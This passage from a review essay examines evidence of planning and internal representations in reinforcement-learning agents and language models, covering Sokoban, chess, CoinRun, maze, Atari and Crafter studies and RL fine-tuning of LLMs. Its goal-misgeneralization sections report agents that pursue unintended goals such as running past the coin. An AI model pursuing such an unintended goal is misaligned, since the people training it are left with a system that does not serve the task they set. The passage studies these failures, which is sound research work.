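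The evidence of planning may not extend to networks without a board-shaped memory. The recurrent network with a flat memory learned to solve most levels, so reward can produce a fairly good Sokoban player without a board-shaped memory, but nobody has shown that such a player plans. Bush and colleagues report further evidence of planning in a ResNet, and preliminary results from a DRC trained on a simple version of Pac-Man. The ResNet has no recurrence, but like the DRC it processes images with kernels that it moves across the board. Bush and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

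The activations spread through a copy of the maze while the agent stands still, and the agent acts on the result afterwards. This is close to what Ramsey requires of a map, which a system can use in place of the thing it represents. A sceptic might compare the activations to water poured into a maze, which flows down every passage. The first water to reach the exit has taken a short route without planning, but it has to flow through the maze itself to do so.

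### Whether the network compares its options

Planning also involves evaluating possible courses of action, and the evidence for this is more mixed. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the DRC does not search, in the sense of generating several plans, predicting the value of each and selecting the best. They found no simultaneously active plans and no estimate of each plan's value. The thinking time a level required was also unrelated to how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine.

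The 2025 study does show that competing routes are active together and that a mechanism selects one. Taufeeque and colleagues now compare the activations to a value function, because targets strengthen a route's activation, obstacles weaken it, and the network selects the route with the stronger activation. But the activations don't seem to measure a route's expected reward. Every step reduces the agent's reward, so a long route should have a lower value than a short one. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by writing two partial routes into the hidden state, one of length 13 and one of length 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one.

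The network normally chooses short routes because they connect first. It therefore evaluates routes only by checking whether they are possible and selecting the earliest or strongest one. This lets it reject a plan because of its consequences, such as running into a wall, but it doesn't calculate which plan would earn the most reward.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, AI safety researchers' term for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal optimisation. This conclusion depends on accepting the path activations as a kind of value, but the evidence that the network constructs and corrects routes holds without that assumption.

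### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have also looked for planning in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network is a transformer that processes the 64 squares of the board in parallel. The attention mechanism can pass information directly between any two squares, so the network, unlike a DRC with its local kernels, doesn't have to spread a plan from neighbour to neighbour.

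Its training differs from the DRC's, however. During training, the network suggests moves, and a separate search program uses the rules of chess to explore where they lead. If π(a) is the share of its effort that the search spent on move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave to that move, training reduces

−Σ π(a) log p(a)

which is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's preferences. The DRC received only a score for what it had done. Leela's network receives, for every position, the conclusion of a search that has already looked ahead with a perfect model of the game.

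Finding look-ahead inside this network would therefore not show that reward alone can produce it. The finding would still be interesting, because the network could have learned to imitate the search by recognising patterns on the board alone. Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that copies a planner almost perfectly. Their behavioural approach couldn't distinguish a copy that looks ahead from one that only recognises patterns, but studying the activations might.

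Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tried this with the network alone, without the search program. They chose tactical puzzles with a single best sequence of moves, in which the first move is hard to judge without considering the later ones. They then replaced the activations at individual squares and found that the squares to which pieces would move later in the sequence had unusually large effects on the network's choice. Cutting a single attention link between two squares also made the correct first move much less likely. They also used a probe to read a later move from the activations.

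"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" concludes that look-ahead plays an important role in many of Leela's tactically complex positions. Its tests followed a single sequence of moves and did not examine whether the network compares alternatives. The paper also does not establish how the network looks ahead, so nobody has an account of Leela comparable to that of the DRC's kernels. Because the tests used puzzles selected as those in which look-ahead should be most useful, they provide little evidence of how often it influences ordinary moves.

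In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and reported evidence that it considers several possible sequences of moves. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network appears to solve partway through its calculation before settling on a different move. The study repeats all three of Jenner and colleagues' analyses on these puzzles to determine whether look-ahead failed or worked normally but was overridden. It concludes that the network has information about where a move leads, but that learned priors, its general expectations about which moves are good, override the look-ahead.

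## Policies that succeed through shortcuts

The blind navigators and the Sokoban network support the informational account. Other policies earn just as much reward in training by learning shortcuts that work only under training conditions. They keep giving the same response after the reason for it has gone, much as the law of effect would predict. Allchin's study included two cases of high reward without state tracking, but the best-known shortcuts come from video games, where researchers break a correlation that held throughout training and observe what the policy does.

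### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

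An agent that runs through the whole level often bumps into the coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a repetition of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. According to the paper, the trained agent plausibly did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

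When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that varying its position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to seek coins wherever they were placed. So the training method can produce a policy that seeks coins. In the ordinary levels, running to the end earned the same reward as seeking the coin, so the reward could not favour either rule.

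"Run to the end" could mean several things. PPO, the method used to train the agents, also trains a critic, an output that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just in front of it. The policy had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall, for which the critic had learned to give high estimates.

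Moving right is close to a response that reward has strengthened, so this result supports the reflexive account. But that account explains only why the agent moves right. To get past an enemy in a new level, the agent has to jump at the right moment, so something in the network must respond to the enemy's position.

### Easier games, lower scores

A policy that fails in a changed game may fail only because the new game is harder. To rule this out, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents mainly on simplified Atari games. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and the easier version stops all the cars. In Frostbite, the player jumps between drifting ice blocks, and the easier version lines them up and keeps them still.

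About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a changed version for 15 minutes each. Their scores rose on 13 games, fell slightly on Bank Heist, and noticeably on Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. The agents had trained on 200 million frames per game, and their performance fell on most of the changed versions. IMPALA was the most robust of the standard deep agents, and its average over a larger set of variations stayed above expert human level, but its performance fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games.

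Agents trained on Pong learn to rely on the height of the opponent's paddle as a shortcut. The paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. The agents' performance drops if the opponent's paddle disappears or behaves differently. Maps of the pixels that influence an agent highlight the ball as well as both paddles, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent follows the ball.

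The Pong agent still has an internal state that carries information. On Shea's theory, this state may represent the ball's height, because its correlation with the ball explains the agent's success. The paddle would then play the same role as the cue in the corridor, and stopping the paddle would make the state misrepresent the ball's height. A shortcut therefore counts against the claim that the agent tracks the ball itself, but not against its having representations.

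The comparison with people is also limited, because people know before they start that a stationary car is harmless, while the agents had only seen moving ones. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their properties instead of the raw image. Colour changes had little effect on these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still reduced their performance sharply. The most robust of them, which use decision trees, lost less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games. Such an agent receives the objects' positions as input, so when it fails, it must be using them in a way that worked only in the original game.

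In the follow-up *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt at least 45 Atari games in code that is easier to modify. They trained PPO agents on the standard versions of 15 of these games, with three training runs per game, and again found that performance fell on most modified versions, including simplified ones. On several games, swapping the images of objects was enough to lower performance, even though the gameplay was unchanged.

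Delfosse and colleagues warn that not every modification is a meaningful test of generalisation, because some change the objective or the best policy. This could happen with the 2025 version of Kangaroo, which makes the game easier by removing the monkeys. In the original, the player earns points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo. An agent that had learned to earn its points by punching monkeys would score less in the easier version even if it tracked everything on the screen.

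### What a CoinRun network detects

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined a network they had trained for about 2 billion steps on an earlier version of CoinRun, again with the coin at the end. The network had no memory and received one small image at a time. The researchers calculated how much the activations in its third layer contributed to the value estimate, and grouped these activations into a few patterns. Several patterns matched kinds of object in the game, including coins, enemies and circular saws.

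To check that the network used these patterns, the researchers edited its weights to make it blind to saws. Saws caused the agent to fail in 0.37 per cent of levels before the edit and 12.76 per cent afterwards, while failures caused by enemies stayed below 0.3 per cent. Such a specific effect is good evidence that the pattern helped the agent avoid saws. Something else helped too, because making the saws invisible to the original network raised failures to 32.20 per cent.

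The patterns could also be wrong. The estimated chance of completing the level once jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. Harding's third criterion requires this kind of error.

Hilton and colleagues' network is relevant to interpreting the moved-coin experiment because it had also trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. It still detected coins, and detecting one raised its value estimate. This shows that a network can learn to detect coins even when running to the end would be enough. However, Langosco and colleagues trained different networks on a slightly different version of the game, and their critic didn't respond noticeably to the coin.

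How much a network detects seems to depend on how varied its training is. Hilton and colleagues varied the number of training levels and trained two networks at each number. Two researchers then judged how many of eight features in each network made sense.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
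| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The figures are averages over both networks and, for the features, both researchers. All the networks completed over 99 per cent of their training levels. In networks trained on only 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly as the agent advanced, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and the features focused on irrelevant background objects. This closely matches the reflexive account. The researchers' judgements were subjective, however, and they could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on. Hilton and colleagues call the link between varied training and interpretable features "highly unproven".

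### Passing the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner, and when the researchers moved it, the agents often went to the corner anyway. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these networks, which was trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five area.

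Mini and colleagues tested this network in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the route to the cheese and the route to the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". One of them, the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, helped predict the choice even after controlling for walking distance. Cheese that is nearby but behind a wall therefore attracts the network more than its walking distance would suggest.

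A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 that are active where the cheese is. This alone would prove little, since the cheese is visible in the image and the network's design preserves the image's layout. So they replaced the activations in the 11 channels with activations from other mazes. The network's preferred action at the junction changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, although the changes in the same-place cases suggest that they carry something else as well.

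The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a high value. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the probabilities of the n moves on the direct path to a target and calculated their geometric mean:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In small mazes without cheese, the probability of each move along the path to the target averaged 0.647 with one edited activation and 0.695 with an edit to all 11 channels. At 0.695 per move, the agent would follow a ten-move path without deviating only about 3 per cent of the time, so the edits are far from giving complete control. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese.

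The edits were least effective for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. Similarly, when Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze whose cheese was far from the corner, the agent ignored the location they indicated. The network can thus encode the cheese's position even when the agent doesn't act on it, and whether the agent acts on it depends partly on where the cheese is. A researcher who saw only the mazes in which the agent went to the corner could easily have concluded that the network didn't register the cheese.

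This is a problem for the simplest reflexive account, in which the agent has only learned to head for the corner. A defender of the relay claim can still describe the cheese as a stimulus that produces approach when it is close enough. But the same channels lead to different moves in different mazes, so the response they produce is to approach a specific place rather than to make a particular turn.

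### Diamonds and inventories

In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, an agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and small amounts for changes in health. It can mine a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe, so a diamond's value to the agent can depend on whether it has one. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) tested whether the critic of a PPO agent trained for 10 billion steps responds to this rule.

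They took 3,483 situations in which the agent was about to mine its first diamond of the episode, and made four versions of each, with or without the diamond and with or without the pickaxe. If V is the critic's estimate, the test was whether

V(diamond, pickaxe) > max{V(diamond, no pickaxe), V(no diamond, pickaxe), V(no diamond, no pickaxe)}

This was true in 95.61 per cent of situations, compared with 25 per cent for random estimates. It also held in 87.67 per cent of situations in a similar test with iron and a stone pickaxe. In a third test, the critic assigned a higher value to a ripe plant than to an unripe one in 99.31 per cent of situations, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

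Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has an implicit world model. Their result rules out a critic that values any visible diamond equally. But in every situation tested, the agent faced a diamond and had the pickaxe in its inventory. In training, that combination often came just before a reward, so the critic could have learned to associate it with reward without storing anything about what mining does. The researchers say they tested only diamonds within immediate reach. They also replaced the missing diamonds with stone, which the agent can mine too, so the comparison isn't completely neutral.

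The critic's estimates also depend heavily on the inventory. The agent has no memory, so it can't count the achievements it has completed, but a fuller inventory usually means that fewer remain. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late situations in 10,000 episodes. In 89.1 per cent of them, the late inventory lowered the estimate in both situations. In a normal episode, the inventory is a sensible guide to how many achievements remain. But when researchers empty it late in an episode, the estimate tends to rise, even though the completed achievements can't earn reward again.

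Naderi and colleagues changed the network's inputs without directly altering its activations. Their tests therefore show which facts and combinations of facts the critic responds to, but not how it does so. The critic could have a single internal state that indicates the diamond is obtainable, or many separate patterns could add up to the same estimate. The tests also concern only the critic, and the permeable wall in CoinRun showed that a policy might not follow its critic's estimates.

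### From failure to absence

Much of the support for the reflexive account comes from inferring that a policy that fails when conditions change never had the relevant information. It helps to check first that the policy is failing by the standard of its own reward. Naderi and colleagues' agent ended 69 per cent of its episodes by walking into lava. Its reward included no penalty for dying in lava but did penalise slowly losing health, and in 99.2 per cent of these cases the agent was low on food, water or energy. A second agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, no longer walked into lava in this way, so the first agent's deaths may not show a failure to recognise a hazard.

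If the failure is real, it has at least three possible explanations. The policy may lack an internal state that tracks the relevant fact, it may have such a state but not use it in that situation, or it may have learned a different goal.

The third explanation is the easiest to test from behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures performance in levels where the intended and suspected goals coincide, which shows whether the policy is still competent. It also measures the score the policy would have received if the suspected goal had earned the reward. A policy that does well on both measures but poorly on the intended goal is probably pursuing the suspected one.

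In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the policy for a small grid with lava is a decision tree that a person can read. Reading the tree was enough to see that the agent hadn't learned the task, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. An agent that gets stuck is not competently pursuing any goal, although the paper presents this as a case of a wrongly learned goal.

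Calling something a goal might still be no more than a convenient description. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well such descriptions predict new choices. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some for one object and others for two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and gave every object a score so that

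P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice of object in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, so the agents had something more stable than a set of unrelated responses.

However, these preferences don't clearly favour the informational account. Brown and Young modelled them with a few numbers that change as training rewards an agent for reaching objects with certain features, an approach partly inspired by theories of associative learning in animals. They also found that if two successive goals share a feature, the agent learns to value the second goal's other feature less, which resembles an effect in conditioning called blocking. A theory of strengthened responses can therefore explain what attracts these agents, although they still have to detect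 the objects and reach them through new mazes.

Behaviour alone can't separate the first two explanations, because a policy that lacks a state and a policy that doesn't use it may act identically. A researcher has to look for the state in the episodes where the policy fails. If a probe with the usual controls finds it there, it was wrong to infer from the failure that the state was absent. The researcher can then change the state. If this changes the policy's action in other episodes but not in those, the policy has the state but uses it only in some contexts. If the action never changes, the researcher may have altered the wrong activations. If the probe finds nothing, the state is more likely to be absent, although the network may encode it in a form that the probe can't read.

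A policy that learns an unintended goal may or may not still represent the object it was meant to reach. The maze network tracks the cheese even though it often heads for the corner. For the CoinRun agents, Langosco and colleagues showed that the coin hardly affects the critic's estimates, but this doesn't establish whether the coin's position is available in the layers that the policy uses. Probing those layers in levels where the agent runs past the coin would help settle this. If the probe found the coin's position, the 2 per cent of levels with moved coins may mainly have taught the agents to use a representation that ordinary training had already produced. If it didn't, those levels probably had to create the representation as well.

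## What reinforcement learning changes in a language model

The maze and Sokoban networks started from random weights, so anything they came to track was learned in training. A language model has already learned to predict a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, and many of its internal states already carry information. If the model then gets better at mathematics, reinforcement learning may have added new internal states or only changed when the model uses the ones it already had.

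Such a model is a policy in the usual sense. It observes the question and everything it has written so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the most common set-up for mathematics, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A popular training method called GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question. It then scores answer i by

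Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. This score takes the place of the return minus the baseline in the policy-gradient update.

If every answer in the group is wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight answers contains a correct one only about 0.8 per cent of the time. Thorndike's cats had the same limitation, since an escape could only strengthen a response that the cat had already made. Practice on easier problems may still help with harder ones, so this limitation doesn't prove that reward can never produce anything new.

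### Solving a problem in 256 attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether trained models solve problems that their base models, the same models before reinforcement learning, cannot. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts will usually fail on the first try, but it has a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one success in 256. To estimate pass@k for a problem, the researchers collected n attempts, of which c were correct, and calculated

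1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. This is the chance that a random choice of k attempts includes a correct one.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on 2,000 competition problems and kept 821 others for testing.

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
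|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model far more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and in tests of programming and visual reasoning. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

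The exceptions were small. One trained model solved a programming problem that its base model had not, and a model trained with another method, Reinforce++, scored about half a point higher than the base model on pass@256 for both sets in the table.

With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. At least one attempt contained valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems the base model had solved, and for 23 of the 25 the trained model had solved. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

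They conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can do. In contrast, a distilled model, which learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, stayed ahead of its base model even at large values of k. They attribute the limit to there being so many possible texts that a model can explore only near what it already tends to write. Text far from that is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

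### Equal scores, different insides

The corridor shows why pass@k isn't enough to determine what has changed inside a model. A policy that turns at random has a pass@1 of 50 per cent and a pass@10 of 1 − (½)¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. If training then gives it the remembered bit, its pass@1 rises to 100 per cent but its pass@10 barely changes, even though training has created the only internal state that carries information about the layout.

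A long mathematical argument is much harder to produce by chance than a correct turn in a corridor, so a base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts must already have most of what the solution requires. But it may still lack an internal state that indicates which of several approaches suits the problem. Training on reward could create that state, and the trained model could then reliably choose an approach that the base model chose only by luck. The two models could therefore have the same pass@256 even if their internal states were quite different.

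A fall in pass@k is equally ambiguous, because a trained model tends to write less varied answers and so may keep an internal state but stop using it. Yue and colleagues sampled from the trained model more randomly, until its output was about as varied as the base model's. The trained model improved slightly but still fell behind the base model at large k, so lower variety can't fully explain the fall.

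### Steering the base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make a base model reason well by changing its activations but not its weights.

They first recorded a trained model's activations as it reasoned, averaged them over each sentence, and sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. They did the sorting with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses each pattern of activations as a combination of a few directions from a fixed list. A category might contain sentences that check a result or set a subgoal. For each category, they then searched for a direction that, added to the base model's activations, would make it continue as the trained model would.

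Finally, the researchers ran both models side by side on new problems. If the models agreed on the next token, the researchers kept it. If the models disagreed, the researchers used the trained model's activations to determine the category, then added the matching direction to the base model, which chose the token.

They measured how much of the improvement this hybrid recovered:

(hybrid − base) / (trained − base)

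On a set of school mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored 69.5 per cent, the trained model 97.2 and the hybrid 95.5, so the hybrid recovered about 94 per cent of the gain from training. Recovery averaged about 76 per cent over four models trained by reinforcement learning and three sets of problems, but only about 11 per cent for the five models whose training included imitation of written reasoning.

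For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the researchers steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. The choice of direction also mattered. Two models that normally recovered about 77 per cent recovered only 20 to 28 per cent when the researchers chose the category at random. Random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the reasoning mechanisms and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches it when to use them. The first claim has good support, at least for the part of the improvement that was recovered. On the harder problems, recovery was only about 50 to 60 per cent for the two largest models trained by reinforcement learning, so something else may be missing there.

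The second half leaves the main question open, because the hybrid gets its timing from the trained model. At every disagreement, the trained model has processed the problem and all the work so far, and its activations determine what kind of step comes next. To backtrack at the right moment, a model needs an internal state that responds to signs of a mistake. The experiment would give the same result whether the base model already had such a state without connecting it to backtracking, or reward created it.

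Even if reward changed only the timing, this would only weakly support the reflexive account as a whole, because reward would be redirecting mechanisms the model had learned from text.

### Learning to present an answer

Part of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.5-billion-weight model through 13 stages of training. For each layer they studied, they trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from all the stages, so that each direction, or feature, kept the same meaning throughout.

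Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest changes were close to the output. Features for arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the start of a new step became stronger, while those for the things and units in a problem became weaker.

Du and colleagues measured strict accuracy, which required a correct answer in the format used in training, and lenient accuracy, which ignored the format. Short training raised strict accuracy from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent and use of the format from 9.2 to 53.3 per cent, but lenient accuracy changed much less. Adding the strengthened features to the base model had nearly the same effect, raising strict accuracy to 19.2 per cent. Early training apparently taught the model mostly to format answers it could already work out.

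After 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, which Du and colleagues accept as a modest improvement in reasoning. They also measured change mainly by a feature's average activation, which could easily miss a new state that matters in only a few problems.

In a related model, the trained version solved 29 problems that the base version got wrong when it always chose its most likely token. The base version solved all 29 within 64 random attempts. However, it succeeded in 23.5 per cent of single attempts, so these problems were already well within its ability.

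### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten published models before and after training and found that between 68.5 and 96 per cent had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for over 8,000 steps, 86 per cent were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from written examples, left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. Six of the ten models learned from fixed sets of data and not from their own attempts, but the other four still had 68.5 to 86 per cent of their weights unchanged.

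Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and got almost the same models. This suggests that the other weights mattered little to the training.

Rounding explains some of this stability. The models store each weight in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), an update has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change the stored value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, while a typical learning rate in reinforcement learning is 0.000003. Most updates are therefore too small to change the stored value on their own, even though training computes an update for nearly every weight. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding exaggerates the pattern but doesn't cause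 it, because reinforcement learning is also consistently biased toward changing some weights more than others.

A model could learn much that is new even if training changes only a small share of its weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion weights, so the 14 per cent that changed amount to over 90 billion, far more than any of the maze or Sokoban networks had in total. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes were spread across almost all layers and were nearly full-rank, meaning that they were not confined to a few directions. The number of changed weights does not show whether training produced new internal states, new uses for old ones, or both.

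Knowing which weights changed doesn't settle the question either. Two runs that differed only in their random seeds changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 60 per cent compared with 37 per cent by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two models trained by reinforcement learning were nearly orthogonal, or unrelated in direction. These findings are compatible, since two models can change the same weights in different ways.

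### Training for longer

Yue and colleagues trained for only a few hundred steps and left open whether much longer training could take a model beyond what its base model can do. ProRL, a method from 2025, makes longer training possible. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover ProRL, explains that ordinary training stalls because the model is penalized for moving away from a fixed copy of the starting model, and as the model changes, this penalty comes to outweigh the reward. ProRL avoids this by regularly replacing the copy with a recent version of the model. Du and colleagues cite this work as reporting that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

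*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports large gains from prolonged training of a model with 1.5 billion weights, including average improvements of 15.7 per cent in mathematics and 25.9 per cent on a test of graduate-level science. These averages don't show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with more attempts. The starting model also did badly on some simple algebra and arithmetic, partly because it formatted its answers poorly, so some of the improvement may again come from better formatting. The claim that training can go beyond the base model appears again in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), for training with a curriculum.

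If a trained model reliably solved problems that its base model failed to solve in thousands of attempts, this would be strong evidence of a new ability. It would be weaker evidence of new internal states, because a model can gain an ability by combining old skills in a new order.

### When it pays to think

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) gives a formal account of how a model-free method could teach an agent to "think", even though thinking earns no reward and changes nothing in the environment.

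In their model, the agent's policy depends on both the environment state s and a thought state τ. At each step, the agent takes either an ordinary action or a thought action, which changes only τ. For a language model, the thought state is the reasoning it has written so far, excluding the answer that the checker evaluates.

Let v(s, τ) be the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it continues with its present policy. A thought action that leads to τ′ delays everything by one step, so its value is γv(s, τ′), where the discount γ is below 1. Training will therefore introduce a thought action only if

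γ v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent's expected return is currently 0.5. A thought that raises the expected return to 0.6 is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the agent does better by thinking unless some ordinary action is worth more than 0.54. A thought that raises it only to 0.55 is worth 0.495, which is less than the agent already expects.

The initial policy matters because it must already act better in one thought state than in another. In Hanna and Corrado's example, an agent moves along a row of ten squares with a goal at one end. It walks away from the goal in the first thought state and towards it in the second. After one round of improvement, the agent switches to the second thought state and then walks to the goal. After ten rounds, it has learned to walk there directly, without switching thought states first.

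They prove that an optimal policy in their model never thinks, since it could take the same action immediately and avoid the delay. The proof assumes that the policy can store the best action for every situation. A real language model has to calculate its next token in a fixed number of layers. Writing down intermediate results may let it solve problems that it couldn't solve in one pass, so thinking could remain useful however long it trained.

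Hanna and Corrado tested whether 11 language models meet their condition by asking them to add five four-digit numbers, with and without a worked calculation in the prompt. The calculation raised one Qwen model's accuracy from about 5 to 96 per cent, and every other model improved too. But the researchers supplied the correct partial sums, which left only one addition to do. The result shows that the models answer better when given the correct intermediate steps, but not how often they would write those steps themselves.

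In another experiment, which didn't involve language, Hanna and Corrado first trained a network by imitation to go to one corner of a small grid after the symbol A and to the opposite corner after B. They then rewarded it only for visiting both corners in order. The network learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. Through reward, it had gained a new ability by learning when to trigger two old ones. A network without the imitation training never learned the task.

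When a language model writes down a partial sum while doing arithmetic, the sum carries information about the problem, and the next step depends on it. A defender of the reflexive account could describe these steps as a chain of strengthened responses, in which each symbol is a stimulus for the next. But a new disposition to write partial sums also gives the model new information to use, even if reward has created no new mechanism for addition.

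### A robot policy trained by imitation

Text is an unusual environment because the model can see everything it has written. Robots are a better test of whether a large pretrained policy represents what its actions will do. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) studies a policy with 7 billion weights that controls a robot arm using camera images and written instructions.

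OpenVLA was trained by behavioural cloning, which means it learned to imitate recorded demonstrations. Molinari and colleagues describe it as a product of reinforcement learning, counting behavioural cloning as a special case. But OpenVLA never received a reward for its own actions, so whatever it represents is not evidence of what training with rewards produces.

The researchers trained probes to predict how the policy's encoding of the camera image would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. The best probes that used the policy's activations explained about 9 to 18 per cent of the variation one step ahead and 52 to 67 per cent thirty steps ahead. They did better in every case than probes that received only the encoded image. At thirty steps, though, the best probes received both the activations and the encoded image, so they had more input than the image-only probes.

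Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an implicit world model, meaning that it represents how the environment changes. However, the future image depends on how the arm is about to move, so the probe may partly be detecting that movement. To show that the policy represents what actions do, a probe would also have to predict the results of actions the policy was not going to take. The study included no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the policy uses the information the probe finds.

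### Giving both models the same text

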